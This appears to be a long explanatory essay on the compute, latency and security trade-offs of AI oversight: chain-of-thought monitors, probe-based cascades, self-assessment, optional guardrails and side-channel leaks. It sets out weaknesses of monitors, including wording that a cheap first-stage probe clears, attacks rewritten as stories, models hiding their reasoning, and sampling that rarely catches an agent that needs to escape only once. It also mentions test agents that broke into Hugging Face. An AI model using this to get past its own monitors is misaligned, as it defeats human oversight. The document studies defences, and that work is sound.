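Reading everything with a powerful model can cost far more. After the Hugging Face breach, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used AI to study what the agents had done. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a message board with 1.2 million file fragments. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on the analysis and had OpenAI raise its rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. That is about $300 per transcript, ignoring the message board. A serious incident can justify spending that much on an investigation, but a company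 could hardly pay that for every task an agent performs.

### The monitorability tax

Monitors like OpenAI's rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. They work less well if the model does important reasoning in its activations and writes little of it down. A company can therefore make another sacrifice for oversight by choosing a model whose reasoning is easier to follow.

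OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how much this would cost. Monitorability here means how well a monitor can predict something about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. OpenAI built 13 tests of three kinds:

- In some, the researchers changed something in the model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint, and asked whether the monitor could tell why the model's behaviour had changed.
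- Others used problems with only a few possible solutions, and the monitor had to work out which one the model had followed.
- The rest used outcomes that the researchers could check independently, such as cheating on a coding task, and asked whether the monitor could predict them.

The main score, g-mean², multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

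For the experiment on model size, OpenAI trained a family of models, using about 100 times as much compute for the initial training of the largest as for the smallest. It gave each the same further training in mathematics, science and coding, then ran each at several reasoning-effort settings, which control how long a model thinks. It compared how easy the models were to monitor when they performed equally well on standard tests.

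A small model that used more reasoning could match a large model that used less, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI's explanation is that a small model does less computation for each token, so more of its reasoning has to appear in the text.

OpenAI calls the extra computation the monitorability tax. For example, if the large model uses 10 units of compute per token and solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, it uses 10,000 units. If the small model uses 2 units per token but needs 8,000 tokens, it uses 16,000 units, and the tax is 60%. If an operator instead spent those 16,000 units on letting the large model think for longer, it would perform slightly better than the small one, so the tax can also take the form of a small loss of ability for the same amount of compute.

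OpenAI did not account for how long an answer takes to finish, which could matter a lot to users. If the small model in the example writes 200 tokens a second and the large one 100, the small one takes 40 seconds and the large one 10. More chips would not remove much of that delay, because each token depends on the ones before it. Since the extra work is part of producing the answer, the tax resembles a processor mitigation more than a separate guard does.

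The evidence is also limited because OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend, perhaps by chance. OpenAI tested the models' abilities on the same kinds of problems they had trained on, so the trade-off might look worse on unfamiliar work. It has since published data and code from the tests so other developers can measure their own models, though some tests use private data.

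OpenAI also tried a method that takes less compute: asking the model a follow-up question such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and monitoring its reasoning about the reply. This helped most when the model had reasoned only briefly the first time. The model's replies revealed less than the reasoning behind them. An operator can ask such questions only in suspicious cases and avoid the extra compute on everything else, but the results were preliminary.

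Written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better, or have certain design changes, can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Some kinds of training also gave models more control over what their written reasoning shows. OpenAI expects both trends to make models harder to monitor as they become more capable. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing", and *Astra is hard to monitor* describes the method as substantially less effective on Astra than on Sol. If small models improve in the same way, an operator who switches to one will still need the extra tokens, but those tokens may reveal less about what the model is doing.

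## How layered checks cut the cost of AI guardrails

Screening all traffic with a separate language model can increase an operator's compute use by about a quarter, as Anthropic's first classifiers did. Developers have since cut this sharply by reusing calculations that the main model has already done and by running the compute-intensive check only on the few exchanges that look suspicious.

### How a probe works

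As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer builds on. A probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the text is harmful. Developers find the weights by training the probe on examples of harmful and harmless text.

The probe's sum takes very little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate the amount for Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. The model has 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each, so a probe that uses them all needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. The main model needs roughly 54 billion, so the probe adds less than 0.001% to its computation.

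The probe scores every token, and the operator has to combine these scores into one verdict. A plain average works badly on long texts. If three tokens in a thousand score 0.9 and the rest score zero, the average is only about 0.003. A moving average avoids this by adding half of each new score to half of the previous average, and the verdict depends on the highest value it reaches. Three tokens in a row at 0.9 raise it from zero to 0.45, then 0.68, then 0.79. A single stray token raises it only to 0.45, so a threshold of 0.6 would flag the run of three and ignore the single token.

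At Anthropic in 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared probes with separate guard models in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They note that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter prompts for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to inference costs. They also tried a method between a probe and a full guard model, in which the main model processes the prompt as usual and a retrained copy of its last layer finishes the calculation by predicting "harmful" or "not".

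| Detector | Compute, as a share of the main model's | How well it detected harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Large separate guard | 25% | The standard to beat |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About as well, or slightly better |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between separate guards costing 2% and 9% |

The computing-power figures for the two less demanding methods are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps its models' design secret. The test covered only prompts about biological weapons. Some came from red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, but they had been attacking other classifiers and did not know about these detectors. An attacker who could practise against the probe might do better.

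### The cascade formula

In a cascade, a cheap first stage checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to an expensive second stage. The average cost is:

total cost = first-stage cost + escalation rate × second-stage cost

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use the escalation rate for harmless traffic, since harmful requests are a negligible share of all traffic. Suppose a probe adds 0.1% to compute and escalates 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier that would add 20% if it checked everything. The total added compute is 0.1% + 0.055 × 20%, or 1.2%. The classifier accounts for almost all of that, so an operator who wants to save more compute should try to escalate fewer exchanges before looking for a probe that uses less compute.

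The formula applies when escalated exchanges are about as long as the others. If the first stage mostly escalates long ones, such as the record of an agent's work, the checks will use more computing power than the formula predicts.

Cascades can also reduce false refusals, because the first stage sends suspicious requests to a second check instead of blocking them. The first stage here flags 5.5% of harmless requests, and blocking them all would make a chat service almost unusable. The second check delays only the flagged requests. In the 2025 tests, cascades that started with a probe or a retrained layer cut computation more than tenfold without much loss of accuracy. Some were slightly more accurate than the expensive classifier alone, because the first stage had already cleared harmless prompts that the second would have flagged.

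### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic built its production system in steps, and the January 2026 paper on Constitutional Classifiers++ gives results for each. The company started with the original pair of classifiers, replaced them with a single "exchange" classifier, then moved to a cascade of two separate classifiers, and finally to a cascade whose first stage is a probe.

Red-teamers tried to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

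| System | Compute (original = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused | Hours to find an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 27 on average, for four that worked on all eight questions |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 100, for one that worked on all eight |
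| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 33 on average |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 30, for the only one |

The paper gives total red-teaming time only for the last system, an estimated 1,736 hours.

The cascade formula explains most of the drop in compute. In the cascade of two classifiers, the first was about a third the size of the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The total was therefore 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything, and the first stage made up 77% of it. Using a probe as the first stage reduces that stage's compute to almost nothing. With 5.5% of traffic escalated, the total falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43, which matches the reduction Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report. Better engineering also helped, since a newer second-stage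 classifier would have cut the exchange classifier's compute to a third even without a cascade.

The ranking by security is much less certain because the counts are so small. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the cascade before it, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none almost half the time. Even at the original design's rate, they would have turned up one or none about 12% of the time. The results are consistent with the final system being at least as secure as its predecessors, but they don't prove that it is more secure. The red-teaming also missed universal attacks on the two-classifier cascade. Experts outside the bounty programme found them, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

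Two of the published comparisons depend heavily on the baseline. The "40x" reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier (150 ÷ 3.5 is 43), which uses more compute than the original design. Relative to the original design, the reduction is about 29x. The 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic announced is relative to an older refusal rate of 0.38%. In the 2026 comparison, the original design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the two systems before it.

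Anthropic's figure of roughly 1% for the added compute is about right, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is 0.8%. According to the announcement, though, the 1% applies to traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, while the December 2025 trial ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The second-stage classifier needs the same computation whichever model it protects, so it adds a higher percentage when the main model uses less compute.

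In that trial the probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or about one in 110 escalated exchanges. The final score for an escalated exchange combines the probe's score and the classifier's, with slightly more weight on the probe's. In earlier tests this worked better than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes.

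### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind reached a similar design for a different danger. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to spot prompts that ask Google's Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to spot because a request to attack a system can look almost the same as a request to defend one.

Their probes use activations from a single middle layer and check only the prompt, whereas Anthropic's use every layer and also check the answer as it is generated. Their cascade also differs in that it passes prompts with very low probe scores, immediately treats those with very high scores as attacks, and sends only the uncertain ones in between to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

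The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor. When the system sent the most uncertain 8% of cases to Flash, it made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues also report a cascade that beat Flash and cost about a fiftieth as much. Sending Flash 8% of prompts of average length would cost about a twelfth as much as sending it all of them, so the two results probably come from different settings.

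Very long prompts caused the most trouble. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, enough for several complete code repositories, and an attacker can hide one harmful request among them. A selection of the results:

| Detector | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe, plain average | 0.5% | 99% | 70% | 48% |
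| Simple probe, moving average | 14% | 2% | 3% | 14% |
| Attention probe, which weights some tokens more than others | 0% | 88% | 2% | 43% |
| The probe chosen for further tests | 1% | 3% | 2% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6% | 9% | 21% |

The plain average misses nearly every attack in a long prompt, for the reason in the earlier example. A moving average catches them but flags many harmless prompts, because a few consecutive tokens out of a million are likely to score high by chance. The chosen probe computes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest. It worked on long prompts even though the researchers had trained it only on shorter ones. Training an attention probe on long prompts gave similar accuracy but cost 22 times as much.

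The most worrying results are in the last column, for which Google's researchers had another model rewrite each attack as a story. The chosen probe missed 42% of the rewritten attacks. Flash missed half as many, but prompts that the probe has confidently cleared don't reach it. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Google has nonetheless deployed probes of this kind in Gemini, where they at least stop less determined attackers.

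A LessWrong digest, *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026*, notes that both companies' systems look for misuse by people and that neither deals with a model that learns during training to evade its own probe. Researchers have also begun using probes to detect models' own misbehaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is cheating to earn a reward, in training or testing, instead of doing the task.

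### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

An operator can also reuse what the main model has stored about a conversation. While answering, the model stores its intermediate calculations for all the text so far in the KV cache, so it doesn't have to reprocess the conversation for each new token. A separate guard has no access to this cache and has to process the whole conversation itself.

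In October 2026, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, described how Anthropic uses the cache:

1. Claude answers the user as usual.
2. The system adds a short instruction, hidden from the user, asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation.
3. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look at it.
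4. The system keeps the assessment out of the rest of the conversation.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), puts the output at about 10 tokens and the added compute at under 2%. That is plausible, because if a conversation is 1,500 tokens long and the hidden instruction takes 20, the instruction and output together add only 30 tokens, or 2%.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the other classifier, so they don't account for harm that both missed. Anthropic trained Claude for this task on assessments by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, so Claude may have inherited that model's blind spots, as 凤凰网 points out. The training did carry over to new subjects, however. When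 Anthropic removed all fraud examples from the training data, Claude still caught at least 80% of fraud.

Self-assessment's false-positive rate of 1% is 20 times the share of traffic that Constitutional Classifiers++ refuses. If 1,000 conversations in a million were harmful, self-assessment would flag 780 of them along with 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its flags would be right. Blocking every flagged answer would anger many users. According to 凤凰网, the system instead groups the flags by customer every night and sends accounts with many serious ones to Anthropic's safety staff. A customer with a single flag is probably innocent, but that becomes unlikely when there are hundreds. In one case, the system uncovered more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse by a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the American authorities' clearing house for such cases.

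Self-assessment did poorly as a blocking check. It reduced the success rate of attacks only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see which wording got them blocked and try another. If the check runs silently after the answer is sent, attackers can't see which wording it flags, but they still get the answer. Silent checks are therefore much better suited to scams and other misuse that goes on for days than to requests where one good answer could do great harm.

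Larger models detect violations better. At the same false-positive rate, the smallest of four models caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. The assessment should therefore improve as Anthropic's models do, without a separate guard to upgrade. The method is weak against a model that has learned to deceive, since such a model could give a false assessment as easily as a false answer.

### OpenAI's layered monitor

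OpenAI monitors its own agents with a longer cascade. In October 2026, it listed the stages that follow the probes: a model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation, and finally people. It also sends onward a random 5% of unflagged activity.

The quality of the reviewing model matters a great deal. When OpenAI ran the system on recorded incidents, it detected 20.4%, 63.4% or 79.6% of them, depending on which of three models reviewed them. OpenAI cautions that prompt tuning also affects these results, so they don't measure the models' ability alone. Still, an operator who chose a reviewer on price could miss four incidents in five instead of one in five.

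Cascades can still use substantial compute. OpenAI's August estimate of about 20% overhead was for monitoring that already began with probes. By the formula, if reviewing an agent's work takes as much compute as producing it, 20% overhead means about a fifth of the work gets a full review. Anthropic's chat classifiers escalate far less, and to a much smaller model. Agents also do many unusual but innocent things, which may be harder for a probe to clear with confidence.

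### What the savings give up

Each stage of a cascade can only catch what the stages before it have passed on:

share caught = share the first stage escalates × share of those the second stage catches

If a probe escalates 90% of attacks and the classifier flags 95% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. A perfect classifier would raise that only to 90%. Attackers can therefore bypass the more powerful classifier by finding wording that the probe scores as clearly safe, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned. Cascades that outperform the classifier alone on a fixed set of prompts may lose that advantage once attackers target the probe.

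Random sampling, as in OpenAI's monitor, is the main remedy, but it adds considerable overhead. In the earlier example, reviewing 5% of the unflagged exchanges would raise the total from 1.2% to 2.1%. The sample lets the operator estimate how many problems the first stage misses. If reviewers find three real problems in it, there are probably about 60 in the unflagged traffic.

Sampling is a poor way to catch any particular event. An incident that the probes miss has a 5% chance of being in the sample, so a reviewer that detects 79.6% of incidents would catch it about 4% of the time. An agent that kept repeating the same behaviour would have an even chance of being caught after about 17 times, or about 68 with the weakest of OpenAI's three reviewers. That may be soon enough for repeated behaviour such as cheating on tests, but it is little protection against an agent that needs to escape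 only once.

Operators also have to rebuild probes for each model, because a probe's weights fit the activations of one model. In a new model, the same position in the list of activations may mean something else. Anthropic's experiments used a probe for Claude Sonnet 4, and its production system needed another for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A separate classifier reads text, so an operator can move it from one model to the next.

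Training the new probe takes less time than finding out whether it is as hard to fool as the old one. Anthropic's researchers needed only about a quarter of their training data, and using more made no difference. Retpoline also replaced a slower protection, and researchers took four years to demonstrate a practical attack on the returns it relied on. The 1,736 hours of red-teaming behind Constitutional Classifiers++ tested one probe on one model, and Anthropic has replaced its leading models several times since.

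## Who can switch AI guardrails off

Several companies may handle a request to a language model. A laboratory trains the model, a cloud platform may host it, and a developer builds a product on it. Each can add guardrails, which it then controls. If the laboratory publishes the model's weights, or parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model with no outside checks.

Cloud computing has a similar split. A tenant can turn off KPTI in its own kernel but can't touch the protections in the provider's hypervisor. An AI developer can likewise change some checks and not others:

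| Who runs the check | Example | How a developer can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory | Built-in protections in Google's Gemini models | No setting turns them off |
| The cloud platform | Content filters on Microsoft's Azure | Loosen them freely, or apply to turn them off |
| The developer | Guardrails in Amazon Bedrock or OpenAI's Agents SDK | Never add them |
| Anyone running open weights | A separate guard model | Never install one |

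### Azure's content filters

Azure customers can rent models from OpenAI and others. By default, Microsoft runs classifiers on every text prompt and answer. The classifiers detect hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate the severity as low, medium or high. Any customer can choose to block only high-severity content. A customer must get Microsoft's approval to turn off the filters on OpenAI's models or to have those filters label harmful text without blocking it.

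Microsoft's *Performance and latency* mentions speed as a reason to apply to have content filters turned off. It advises customers that filtering adds delay, and that for some lower-risk uses "disabling the content filters to improve performance might be worth exploring". It doesn't give the length of the delay, so a customer would have to measure it to know whether turning the filters off is worthwhile.

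Customers can also remove the delay without giving up the filters. In the default streaming mode, Azure buffers text until the filters have passed it, then releases it in chunks. With the Asynchronous Filter, Azure sends each token immediately and checks it afterwards. In *Content streaming*, Microsoft promises a warning within about 1,000 characters of any violation, or roughly 170 words of English. After the warning, the text stays on the user's screen unless the developer has written code to remove it.

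Microsoft reserved this mode for "approved, trusted customers" when it announced it in November 2023, but the mode is now open to all customers. Developers may come across it while trying to fix a slow product. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for the popular programming toolkit AI SDK, lists the asynchronous filter as a solution that users have reported. The advice doesn't mention that harmful text may then reach the screen.

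Microsoft gives customers one reason to keep the default. If the filter detects copyrighted material only after Azure has sent it, the customer may lose Microsoft's promised protection against copyright claims. That protection will matter little to a developer whose product is unlikely to reproduce song lyrics or published code. Chrome's developers used a similar incentive when they offered SharedArrayBuffer only to pages that accepted stricter isolation.

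A request can also go unfiltered without anyone choosing to turn the filter off. If the filtering system is down or can't finish in time, Azure completes the request without it and adds an error message to the response. This keeps products running during a fault, but an application that ignores the message will show the unchecked answer like any other.

A customer can assign one guardrail to a model and another to an agent that uses it, and Microsoft lets the agent's guardrail completely replace the model's. In one of Microsoft's examples, the model's guardrail covers violence, but Azure doesn't scan the commands the agent sends to its tools for violence because the agent's guardrail lacks that check. Someone who reviewed only the model's settings would miss this.

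The same guide describes the severity settings backwards, calling "Low" the least restrictive and "High" the most. "High" flags only the worst content, while "Low" flags everything of low severity and above, which Microsoft's filtering guide correctly calls the strictest configuration. A cautious developer who trusted the first guide's description would choose the weakest filter available without approval.

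### Filters that start switched off

Google has loosened the defaults for Gemini's adjustable filters over successive models. These filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and now attempts to bypass the other filters. An earlier version of Google's documentation listed the default as "Block some", which stopped content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. Google later changed the default to "Block none" for most categories on newer stable models. Google's *Safety settings* now lists it as "Off" for Gemini 2.5 and all later models.

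Google's stated reason for leaving the adjustable filters off by default is "the model's inherent safety", not speed. Canonical reasoned similarly when it removed Spectre protections from Intel's graphics software because the kernel already had its own. Both decisions remove a layer that would help if the remaining protection failed. If someone finds a way past the model's training, a developer who kept Google's default has no adjustable filter as a backup. Microsoft, by contrast, made its Windows Server defaults stricter in newer versions.

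"Off" also gives a developer less information than "Block none" did. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* says that "Off" returns no safety data with an answer. The developer therefore can't use the filter's ratings to see how often the product generates something questionable. That would be the most useful evidence for deciding whether to turn the filter on.

Developers cannot switch off some protections. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms covered by Gemini's built-in protections, which apply to every prompt and answer. It makes sense to give developers control over protections against insults but not over these, because a chatbot's insults mostly hurt the product's own users, who can complain to the developer or leave, while the victims of a weapon or a cyberattack may have no connection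 with the product.

Amazon Bedrock, a service for running models from many companies, lets customers choose whether to add its guardrails. AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration* marks the field that names a guardrail as optional. A customer who adds one gets the blocking mode by default. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* also offers an asynchronous mode with "no latency impact". That mode can't mask personal information, presumably because the text has already been sent.

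Customers can keep the blocking mode and check less often. For Bedrock's agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) sets the default interval between checks at 50 characters, or eight or nine words. A 3,000-character answer needs about 60 checks at that interval but only three if the customer raises it to 1,000. The user then waits longer for each piece of text, but the guardrail has more context for each check, which may make it more accurate.

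Programming assistants give customers a strong reason to adjust guardrail settings, because they produce long answers and repeatedly reread the same code. AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* warns that badly configured guardrails can make these tools slower and more expensive, or make them exceed Bedrock's limits and have their requests rejected. AWS uses this to argue for configuring the guardrails properly, but they are optional, so a developer with a deadline can also remove them.

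### Agents that run ahead of the check

The guardrails in OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, are also optional. A developer can write an input guardrail, which checks the user's request, and choose whether the agent waits for the check to finish. OpenAI's separate guardrails library holds back output by default, but in the Agents SDK the agent and the input check start together by default. OpenAI's *Guardrails* recommends the blocking mode, in which the agent waits, "when you prefer safety and cost over latency", so the SDK's default suits developers who put latency ahead of safety and cost.

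The parallel mode works much like speculative execution. The agent proceeds before the check finishes, on the assumption that the check will pass, which it usually does. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends parallel checks "when lower latency matters more than avoiding speculative work".

A processor can discard most of the effects of a wrong guess, but the SDK can't undo what a tool did if the agent used it before the guard finished. Suppose an agent first uses a tool two seconds after a request arrives. A simple guard that takes 0.11 seconds, like Llama Guard 3 in Sai and colleagues' tests, would stop it in time. The larger GuardReasoner, which took 4.41 seconds, would flag the request more than two seconds after the agent had cancelled an order or deleted a file.

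Developers can avoid this by making the agent wait for the input check to finish, attaching a guardrail to the tool itself, or requiring a person's approval before sensitive actions. OpenAI recommends approval for cancellations, edits and shell commands. For cybersecurity work, it advises developers to refuse an action if the reviewer is unavailable or too slow. Azure instead lets requests through when its content filters are unavailable or too slow.

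The guardrails also cover less than a developer might expect. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that gives the final answer. In a chain of three agents, neither kind checks what the second agent does. Tool guardrails can fill that gap for tools the developer has written, but they don't apply to the SDK's built-in tools for running shell commands, editing files and operating a computer.

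Developers who write their own checks can also make simple mistakes. An example in OpenAI's *Guardrails* is supposed to stop a customer-service agent from doing people's maths homework, but the condition in the code is reversed, so it would let homework through and block everything else. That error would show up on the first day, because ordinary customers would get no answers. But if a mistake makes a guardrail pass everything, the product works normally and the developer may never notice.

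### Refusals and open weights

Computer security teams complain mostly about refusals, which they can find more disruptive than delay. Their work requires them to examine malicious software and explain how attacks work, and a guardrail may not be able to tell this apart from planning an attack. Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's security research group Talos, that every such refusal forces an analyst to do the work by hand while an attacker may still be inside the network.

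Bianco's main example comes from the July 2026 breach in which OpenAI's test models got into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual cloud model, the model refused. The company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with fewer restrictions, though Bianco doesn't say how much. He also points out that Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models, so an ordinary company would have found the switch harder.

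The same breach led OpenAI to expand the monitoring of its own models. The two reactions are compatible because OpenAI was watching for dangerous actions by its agents, while Hugging Face needed help understanding an attack. But a guardrail that allows or blocks requests mainly by subject can't meet both needs. OpenAI's approved access to models for authorised cybersecurity work allows for the difference because it depends on who is asking, though approval is of little use in an emergency unless it is already in place.

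Bianco believes attackers avoid these refusals. He writes that after laboratories banned state-sponsored groups, the groups moved their work to models they ran themselves. They can choose an open-weight model that rarely refuses, or use "abliteration", which removes a model's safety training. He doesn't estimate how many attackers have done either. A ban still hinders an attacker if the replacement is less capable or harder to run, though Bianco thinks the best open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning.

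He recommends that companies measure how often their models refuse, then keep a less restricted model as a fallback or use one that doesn't refuse at all. Using the fallback only for refused security tasks keeps the laboratory's guardrails on the rest of a team's work, whereas moving everything to an unrestricted model also removes protections that never interfered with that work. The mitigations=off setting similarly removes even the repairs that barely slow a machine.

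The settings pages list the checks available to developers, but they don't show how many products run those checks or how many customers have moved to asynchronous filtering. The platforms could count both from their own records. When an open-weight model runs on a private machine, even the laboratory that published the weights can't see which checks, if any, run alongside it.

### Whisper Leak

AI services also have side channels, which makes it possible to see how AI companies respond to the kind of problem processor makers faced. One comes from streaming, where a chat service sends its reply piece by piece. The service encrypts each piece, but encryption barely changes its length, so the message carrying "extraordinary" is longer than the one carrying "cat". Someone who can watch the traffic, such as an internet provider, a government or a stranger on the same Wi-Fi network, can see the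 size and timing of each message but can't read the words.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether this sequence reveals what a conversation is about. The two Microsoft researchers did the following for each of 28 models:

1. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times.
2. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora, and recorded the size and timing of the encrypted replies.
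3. They trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from those records alone.
4. They tested the classifiers on versions of the question that they had kept out of the training.

An attack scores 100% if its classifier finds every target conversation without a false alarm. The best attack scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. Google's and Amazon's models were harder to attack, with scores between 71% and 84%.

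A real eavesdropper would face far more unrelated traffic, so McDonald and Bar Or also projected the results to 10,000 unrelated conversations for every target. For the same number of models, 17, they projected that an attacker could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

That projection rests on little data. For four of the models, the share of correct flags falls from 100% to 10.5% when the attacker tries to catch half the targets instead of a fifth. A single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated test conversations would produce exactly that drop. The test had no false alarms when the attacker sought only a fifth of the targets, but it was too small to rule out a true rate of one in 2,300. At that rate, less than 5% of the attacker's flags would be correct. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projection conservatively, though they also expect attacks to improve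 with more data and longer conversations.

Even a weak version of the attack could hurt people. A government looking for dissidents might be willing to question 20 people to find one. It could also watch the same person over many conversations to become more certain.

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that resisted them more than most:

| Defence | What it costs | Attack score before | Attack score after |
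|---|---|---|---|
| Padding each message with random text | A little more data | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | Text appears in larger pieces | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding fake messages | Two to three times the traffic | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Sending tokens in groups worked much better on most of the other models the researchers tried. None of the three defences slows the model itself or needs a better chip, so they take little speed or computing power compared with most of the processor mitigations.

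The drop from padding looks small, but Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes the remaining risk on Azure as no longer practical, which may be right. In the main experiment, the attack scored 93.4% against Azure's copy of GPT-4o mini without padding, and the projection was that an attacker catching a tenth of the targets would be right only 2.3% of the time. A few points on the score can therefore separate a useful attack from one that produces mostly false alarms, although the 2.3% figure is as uncertain as the other projections.

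McDonald and Bar Or began warning the companies in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixes in place by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Others declined to act, for various reasons, and several never replied despite repeated messages. In its public announcement, Microsoft praised an "industry-wide response" and named the four companies that had acted, but did not mention the refusals. Cloudflare had added random padding to its own AI products in 2024, after an earlier attack reconstructed the text of answers from token lengths.

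OpenAI turns its padding on by default, but developers can switch it off "to optimize for bandwidth if you trust the network links", according to *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions.Builder* in the documentation for its Java library. OpenAI describes the saving as small, and it goes to the developer. The person whose conversation might leak usually has no way to know that the padding is off.

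Switching the padding off is reasonable in some cases, such as on a private connection between a company and OpenAI. The setting covers only the link between OpenAI and the developer's application. If the application passes each token on to the user's phone or browser as it arrives, an eavesdropper on that second link can see a similar pattern of sizes unless the developer pads that traffic too.

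### Shared prompt caches

Prompt caching is another source of leaks. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions or a document that someone asks several questions about. A provider can store the model's calculations for that text and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way, so the answer begins sooner and takes less computing power.

If different customers share the cache, an attacker can test a guess about another customer's prompt by sending a prompt that begins with the suspected text and timing the first token of the reply. A fast reply suggests that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same opening. The last step of a Spectre attack also uses timing to infer what is in a cache.

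Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024 (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*). They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then sent a prompt that matched the first 95% of it from another. They compared the response time for the second prompt with that for an entirely new one. They repeated this 250 times and reported caching only if chance would produce such a difference less than once in 100 million tests.

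Researchers found caching at eight providers. At seven, including OpenAI and Azure, at least one model shared its cache among all customers. OpenAI did this with a model that converts text into numbers for searching. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku each shared their cache only within a customer's organisation.

Stealing an unknown prompt this way would be difficult. The attacker has to guess the opening correctly, and the test used prompts several thousand tokens long to make the time difference easy to measure. The risk is greater when most of the text is predictable. If a company puts each client's name into a standard form, an attacker who has the form can try names until one gets a quick response.

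Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or explaining their caching more clearly. With separate caches, a provider has to process the same opening again when a second customer sends it, but most repeated text probably comes from a single customer's product and can still be reused. Separating caches is a better trade-off than turning caching off, much as core scheduling was better than turning SMT off.

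The separation works only if the provider can tell its customers apart. Many developers reach models through a relay, a service that offers access to several providers with a single account. If the relay sends everyone's prompts under its own credentials, the provider sees one organisation and may let all the relay's customers share a cache. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) investigates whether OpenRouter, one such relay, reopens the leak in this way.

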